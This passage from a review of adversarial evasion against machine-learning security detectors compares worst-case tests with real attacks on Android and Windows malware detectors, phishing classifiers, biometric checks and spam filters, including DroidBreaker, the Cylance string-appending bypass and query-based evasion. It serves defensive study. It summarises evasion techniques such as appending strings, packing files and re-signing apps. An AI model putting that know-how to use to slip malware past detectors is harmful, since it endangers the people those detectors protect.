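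The robust network alone caught 12.4% of malware after 100 changes, compared with 19.9% for the full system, and it exceeded the permitted false positive rate. The sequence therefore added something beyond adversarial training. Further tests by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues are less clear. One sequence of networks caught 40.1% of malware after 25 changes, while averaging the outputs of two of the same networks caught 21.3%. But the sequence had a false positive rate of 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the average, so part of its advantage came from flagging more apps.

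The same caution applies to the competition table. DeepTrust used almost all of the permitted 1%, while Sec-SVM used less than half and could have caught more malware with a lower threshold. The attacker also could use only DeepTrust's output. An attacker who knew both networks could attack them together, which is how PAD-SMA's pair of networks failed. DeepTrust's curve under perfect knowledge may therefore be lower.

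In the track with real changes to apps, the attacker knew neither the detector nor its features. The detection rate of C-PCT, the best official entry, fell from 59.2% to 35.8%. DeepTrust was not an official entry in this track, but in the same test its rate fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%. In the track on changes over time, DeepTrust came second, just behind Drebin, which had been useless under the strongest feature attack.

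### When altered malware has the same features

All of these methods assume that disguised malware still differs from legitimate inputs in some feature. If it doesn't, the detector receives the same numbers in both cases and must give the same answer. Suppose that altered malware has exactly the same distribution of features as legitimate apps. Then for any classifier

detection rate = false positive rate

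A detector limited to 1% false positives would catch 1% of the malware. Lowering the threshold would increase both rates equally, and retraining on more disguised samples wouldn't help.

The limit also applies when only some of the malware is indistinguishable from legitimate apps. If 90% of the malware has the same distribution as legitimate apps and the other 10% is easy to recognise, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 10.9% of the malware, which is all of the easy 10% plus 1% of the remaining 90%.

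The mimicry attack by Demontis and colleagues came close to this limit after many changes, even though it removed nothing from the manifest. They also trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, because the attacker could add these but not remove them. This version detected significantly less malware than the other detectors even without an attack. Features that attackers can't remove help only if legitimate apps rarely have them. If legitimate apps often request the same permissions as malware, the attacker doesn't need to disguise those requests, and the designer needs other information, such as what the app does when it runs.

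## Does the worst case overstate what real attackers achieve?

The standard test probably overstates what most attackers achieve today, but it can come close to what a skilled one could achieve. It assumes that the attacker disguises every malicious sample (coverage), knows the trained detector (knowledge), and can turn each disguise into a working file, message or fake (feasibility). Any of these assumptions could be too pessimistic. Recent experiments have weakened the objection to the feasibility assumption, at least for Android malware. They also suggest that attackers can often make up for missing knowledge with a few queries and more changes. Researchers know much less about coverage.

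### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack real detectors mostly use simple tricks. Their main evidence comes from the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. It could not classify 9,174 of them with confidence and passed these to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these to find 100 pages that someone might have designed to confuse the classifiers.

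The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped the logo on 20. Some pages combined several methods. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades, and none of the methods requires knowing a classifier's parameters.

Nobody can tell from the logs what share of phishing pages are disguised, because a page that completely fooled the detector would have received a confident verdict and never reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also accept that they can't prove how a particular page was made, short of asking the attacker. They doubt on economic grounds that phishers compute gradients, since blurring a logo takes little effort and often works.

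The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, showed little sign of sophisticated evasion in August 2022. It held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" returned only two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence, because a company may not notice a successful evasion and may not report one that it does notice.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detection. An outsider can't see the gradients of a company's detector, and the detector isn't designed to answer an outsider's queries. Its features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them one at a time. The paper considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector, and concludes that the drawbacks of most defences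 against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in this field.

These arguments are about the attacker's method, but a detection curve depends only on the disguises the attacker finds. In the six-word spam filter, obscuring "free" is the best single change to a message that contains it, whether the spammer calculates this or learns it by sending test messages. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) discusses an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of computing a gradient. Such an attacker may need more attempts but could still find a good disguise.

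### Perfect fakes

The fingerprint and face check tested by Biggio and colleagues shows how a simulation can overestimate what attackers can do. Perfect copies of faces raised the share of accepted impostors from 0.1% to 10%, and perfect copies of fingerprints raised it to about 70%. The impostors knew whom to imitate and which traits the system checked, but not how the classifier worked. The simulation was therefore worst-case because it assumed that every impostor had a perfect copy.

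Testers usually make fake fingers and photographs and present them to such a system's sensors. Biggio and colleagues avoided this laborious work by assuming that the fakes were perfect copies. They acknowledged that this assumption might be too pessimistic and were working on more realistic models of fakes.

Even poor fakes could matter, though. Suppose only one fingerprint copy in ten is perfect and the other nine are no better than having no copy. The system would then accept

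0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 7.1%

of the impostors who present one. That is a tenth of the simulated figure but about 70 times the ordinary rate. The perfect-fake test would be a bad forecast of the number of break-ins, but it would still have correctly warned the designer that an impostor may get in by faking only one of the two traits.

### Malware that no longer works

A feature-space attack on a malware detector changes just the detector's input numbers. It is feasible only if it corresponds to a problem-space attack, which has to produce a working app.

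One edit to a real app may change several features. Let Eᵢⱼ be 1 if edit j adds feature i, −1 if it removes that feature, and 0 if it does neither. With a linear detector, making edit j alone changes the score by

w₁E₁ⱼ + w₂E₂ⱼ + … + wₙEₙⱼ

Suppose an edit to an app hides a suspicious feature with a weight of 1 but requires new code that adds another feature with a weight of 1. The edit leaves the score unchanged, but a feature-space attack that ignored the second feature would appear to lower it by 1. If each edit affects exactly one feature and the app still works, feature-space attacks are equivalent to attacks that edit the app itself.

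*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects in an attack that Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2020, which copies pieces of legitimate apps into malware. The original program built only 4 of 100 altered apps aimed at Drebin and none aimed at Sec-SVM, the version of Drebin with capped weights. After repairs, it got every app past both detectors but changed far more features than planned. It changed an average of 20.7 features instead of 5.0 for Drebin, and 26.6 instead of 13.3 for Sec-SVM.

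Many earlier studies checked only that an altered app could be installed and started. Scano and colleagues ran the original and altered versions of each app on a real phone for four minutes, using an automated user that explored both in the same way. They compared the error logs and each version's calls to selected parts of the operating system. An altered app failed the test if it crashed or no longer made a call that the original had made.

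| Attack | Built and installed | No errors in the logs | Same calls as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

For the repaired attack, the paper's text gives 38 instead of 32. ADE, an attack that both adds and hides parts of an app, produced no usable apps from the new data, so Scano and colleagues tested apps that ADE's creators had released. Nearly all of the apps in the table can be installed, so a study that checked only installation would have counted many useless disguises as successes.

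These failures support the view that worst-case tests overstate the threat. If most altered malware is broken, a detector that misses it has let through programs that can't carry out an attack.

### DroidBreaker matches the feature-space worst case

DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues' own attack, makes much smaller edits. With full knowledge of the detectors, it got all 100 test apps past both Drebin and Sec-SVM. It changed an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, the same averages as a feature-space attack that could change any feature without side effects. So in this experiment, the feature-space test didn't exaggerate how easy the detectors were to evade.

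DroidBreaker increased the size of apps by 0.17% on average, compared with 23.87% for the repaired attack that copies code. It modified about nine components of each app, such as permissions, web addresses or system calls, while the other attack modified more than 900.

Apps altered by DroidBreaker kept their behaviour in 46 of 50 runtime tests. Two of the four failures were apps that also broke when the researchers disassembled and reassembled them unchanged. In the other two, the monitoring software couldn't follow all the calls. DroidBreaker may therefore have broken none of the four. But 50 apps is a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval for the 92% success rate runs from about 81% to 97%.

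The feasibility objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now. With the tools of that time, an attacker who wanted a working app would have needed many more changes than a feature-space test suggested, and the app might still not have run. The detectors already had these weaknesses, but attackers lacked a reliable way to exploit them. A designer who dismisses a bad test result because nobody can build the disguised samples is relying on attackers' tools not to improve.

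This result is about detectors that inspect an app's files without running it. Scano and colleagues did not study detectors that observe an app as it runs, and leave them for future work. Changing what such a detector records could be harder, since the attacker would have to change what the app does while keeping the part that steals data or money.

### What counts as a working disguise

According to Scano and colleagues, Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for a problem-space attack. The edits must be possible in the file format, preserve the app's behaviour and survive simple cleaning of the file, and the result must not look odd to users or analysts.

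Scano and colleagues consider the last two unnecessary. They argue that automatically removing unused code is difficult and error-prone, that no machine-learning malware detector yet does it, and that evading a detector is a different goal from fooling a human analyst. This seems reasonable for an app that nobody will inspect, but their attack adds system calls in code that never runs, so its success depends partly on detectors not learning to ignore such code.

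A phishing page makes money only if the victim believes it. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Some pages fooled most participants, while others fooled few. Removing the logo may get a page past an image classifier but also make visitors suspicious. A test that counts every page that evades the detector as a success therefore overstates the harm.

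### Disguises made without looking at the detector

An attacker who knows nothing about a detector may gain little by disguising malware. Demontis and colleagues tested this by passing Android malware through DexGuard, a commercial program that developers use to protect legitimate apps from copying. The detectors still caught at least 90% of the malware. By comparison, two well-chosen feature changes reduced the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%.

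DexGuard can rename parts of an app, encrypt its text and hide much of its code. But it usually leaves the names of system calls readable and hardly changes the manifest, so many of the features Drebin uses survive. The result suggests that an attacker's knowledge of the detector matters, since the tool altered every app heavily but missed many of those features. Demontis and colleagues warned that other tools, which load an app's whole code only when it runs, might completely defeat detectors that inspect files.

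In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested a similarly uninformed attacker on Windows programs. They made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, stopping if the file got past the detector. The changes, such as renaming a section or adding bytes at the end, didn't affect what the programs did. Only 20 files evaded MalConv, the neural network that reads raw program files, and 3 evaded a model that counts short byte sequences.

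The same kind of network did far worse in the experiment on non-negative weights, where an attacker who knew all of MalConv's parameters got 95.4% of malware past it by adding data. The two experiments used different changes and may have used different training data, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much that knowledge helped, but a difference between 2% and 95% is hard to explain without it. CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* reports that Fleshman himself won a contest in 2019 by getting every file past machine-learning detectors with added text.

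Commercial products were less resistant to the random changes. Fleshman and colleagues tested four antivirus programs that weren't advertised as mainly using machine learning, and which they couldn't name under the licence terms. Between 130 and 783 of the 1,000 files evaded each program. The program that 783 files evaded had caught 99.5% of unaltered malware in the full test set, the highest rate of any detector in the study.

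The comparison somewhat favours the two research models because they flagged more legitimate files (7.9% and 9.3%) than the antivirus programs did (between 0.6% and 6.6%). But the antivirus program that 783 files evaded flagged 5.7%, not much less than the research models, so a stricter threshold can't explain most of the difference in evasion. Fleshman and colleagues suspect that the antivirus programs rely on exact patterns, which small changes can break.

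They also compressed the full set of test files with UPX, a common free tool that legitimate developers also use. One antivirus program's detection rate fell from 99.5% to 60.8%, while another's rose from 91.9% to 95.2%, probably because it can unpack such files. The research models still caught more than 92% of the malware, but wrongly flagged 25% and 32% of the compressed legitimate files.

A third technique hid a malicious routine inside legitimate programs by reusing instructions already in them. Three of the four antivirus programs flagged about 1% of the infected files, and the fourth flagged 33%. The research models flagged 15% and 19%, but they had wrongly flagged nearly as many of these files before the infection. An attacker with no knowledge of a detector can therefore come close to the worst possible outcome if the technique happens to remove the signs the detector relies on.

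### What a few queries can buy

Attackers often have some access to a detector, even if they can't see inside it. Scano and colleagues simulated an attacker who doesn't know the features or parameters but can submit altered apps and see their scores. They allowed up to 40 queries per app and compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack designed for the same situation. The table below shows the share of 100 apps from 2020 to 2022 that each attack got past three detectors. The APIGraph detector accounts for which system calls have similar meanings.

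| Attack and detector | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker against Drebin | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| DroidBreaker against Sec-SVM | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| DroidBreaker against APIGraph | 66% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| AdvDroidZero against Drebin | 10% | 16% | 27% | 31% |
| AdvDroidZero against Sec-SVM | 15% | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| AdvDroidZero against APIGraph | 9% | 18% | 27% | 30% |

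These figures include altered apps that no longer work. Excluding those apps, Scano and colleagues estimate that with 40 queries DroidBreaker succeeds 78% to 88% of the time and AdvDroidZero 17% to 19%. They multiplied each raw success rate by the average share of apps that kept their behaviour, which assumes that broken apps are as likely to evade a detector as working ones.

DroidBreaker got at least 94% of apps from 2018 past each of four detectors within ten queries, while AdvDroidZero got between 45% and 88% past them. A tester who used only AdvDroidZero, the older attack, could have concluded that query access isn't very dangerous, especially for the newer apps.

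Without knowledge of the detector, DroidBreaker still succeeded against Drebin and Sec-SVM almost as often, but it modified an average of about 330 components per app, compared with about nine when it had that knowledge. A curve that assumes perfect knowledge may therefore correctly predict that the attacker will succeed but greatly understate the attack strength required. If attackers really are limited to ten changes, knowledge of the detector matters much more.

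A limit on queries would give only modest protection against this attack, since most of its successes came within the first ten. Hiding the score might help more, but the attack also reduced detection when Scano and colleagues gave it less information. They tested it on VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with about 70 commercial scanners, and used only the number that flagged each app. Within ten queries, the average share of scanners flagging an app fell from 27% to 13%. Signing the apps again with a different certificate was enough to lower it to 22%, so part of the drop came from scanners that relied on recognising the exact file.

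Other attackers have done less damage. In the 2025 Android competition, an attacker who knew neither the detector nor its features barely lowered DeepTrust's detection rate. Scano and colleagues used apps from the same competition but didn't test DeepTrust, so their results don't show whether a better attack would have defeated it.

People can also evade detectors by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The entrants couldn't inspect the detectors but could submit any page and see its score. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

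Those teams used between 320 and 9,982 queries, but the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. The winning team used the fewest, and its two members took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. A single person came third with 608 queries in 12 days. The team that used 9,982 queries seems to have automated much of its work. A real phisher might prefer to automate, because computer time is usually cheaper than an expert's time.

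### One disguise for many files

If each disguise takes a day of expert work, an attacker will disguise only valuable samples. The assumption that every malicious sample is disguised becomes much more plausible when a single disguise works on almost any of them. Two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber found such a disguise in 2019 for Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network. After analysing the product, they chose a list of text strings that made malicious files look harmless to it when added to them.

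TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers as saying that the strings worked on all ten leading malware samples of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security warning, puts the reported success rate at about 85% and says that Cylance's own tests found 50%. The center judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

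In the Cylance case, the researchers had to study the product closely, but only once. Anyone with their list of text to add could then have used it without understanding the neural network. Adding the same text to another file takes almost no effort, so the rational attacker in the cost model of Dalvi and colleagues would do it for every file that the product would otherwise catch.

A shared disguise also gives the defender something to look for. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and had distributed a fix by 21 July. The fix removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features in similar ways, but they would have to find new tricks.

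In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not finding a disguise. If he is right, high coverage is cheap at first but becomes expensive to maintain after a few days.

A detector can do badly in a worst-case test and still work well in practice, possibly because attackers disguise few of their files. Suppose a detector catches 95% of undisguised malware and 5% of disguised malware. Its detection rate falls in proportion to the share of malware that is disguised. If attackers disguise a random 2% of their files, it still catches 93.2%, and the company using it would see little wrong. But if somebody publishes a tool that disguises any file, that share could rise quickly, and the detection rate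 could approach 5% before the company has a fix. The low rate of sophisticated attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues infer from the phishing logs is therefore a much stronger reason to expect small losses now than next year.

### The rest of the security system

A test may measure the classifier accurately on all three counts and still overstate the damage, because most companies don't rely on a single classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam in four stages. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting faster than ordinary users do. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, which is what attackers disguise in most research on evading spam filters.

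Suppose the content classifier detects a share D of malicious posts, and the other stages stop a share r of those that it misses. The whole system then detects

D + (1 − D)r

Suppose an attack lowers the classifier's detection rate, D, from 90% to 20%. If the other stages stop half of the malicious posts that the classifier misses (r = 50%), the whole system's detection rate falls from 95% to 60%, which is half the classifier's drop.

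Having several stages also makes it harder for the attacker to learn. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which stage was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Repeated queries over a short period can trigger the first stage. The attacker in the DroidBreaker experiment had a much easier task because they received a clear score after every attempt.

But a company that measures r on ordinary spam may overestimate it for posts that evade the content classifier, because a spammer skilled enough to write them may also be better than average at imitating a normal user. To find out, the tester would have to attack the whole system, including its accounts and rate limits, instead of only the classifier.
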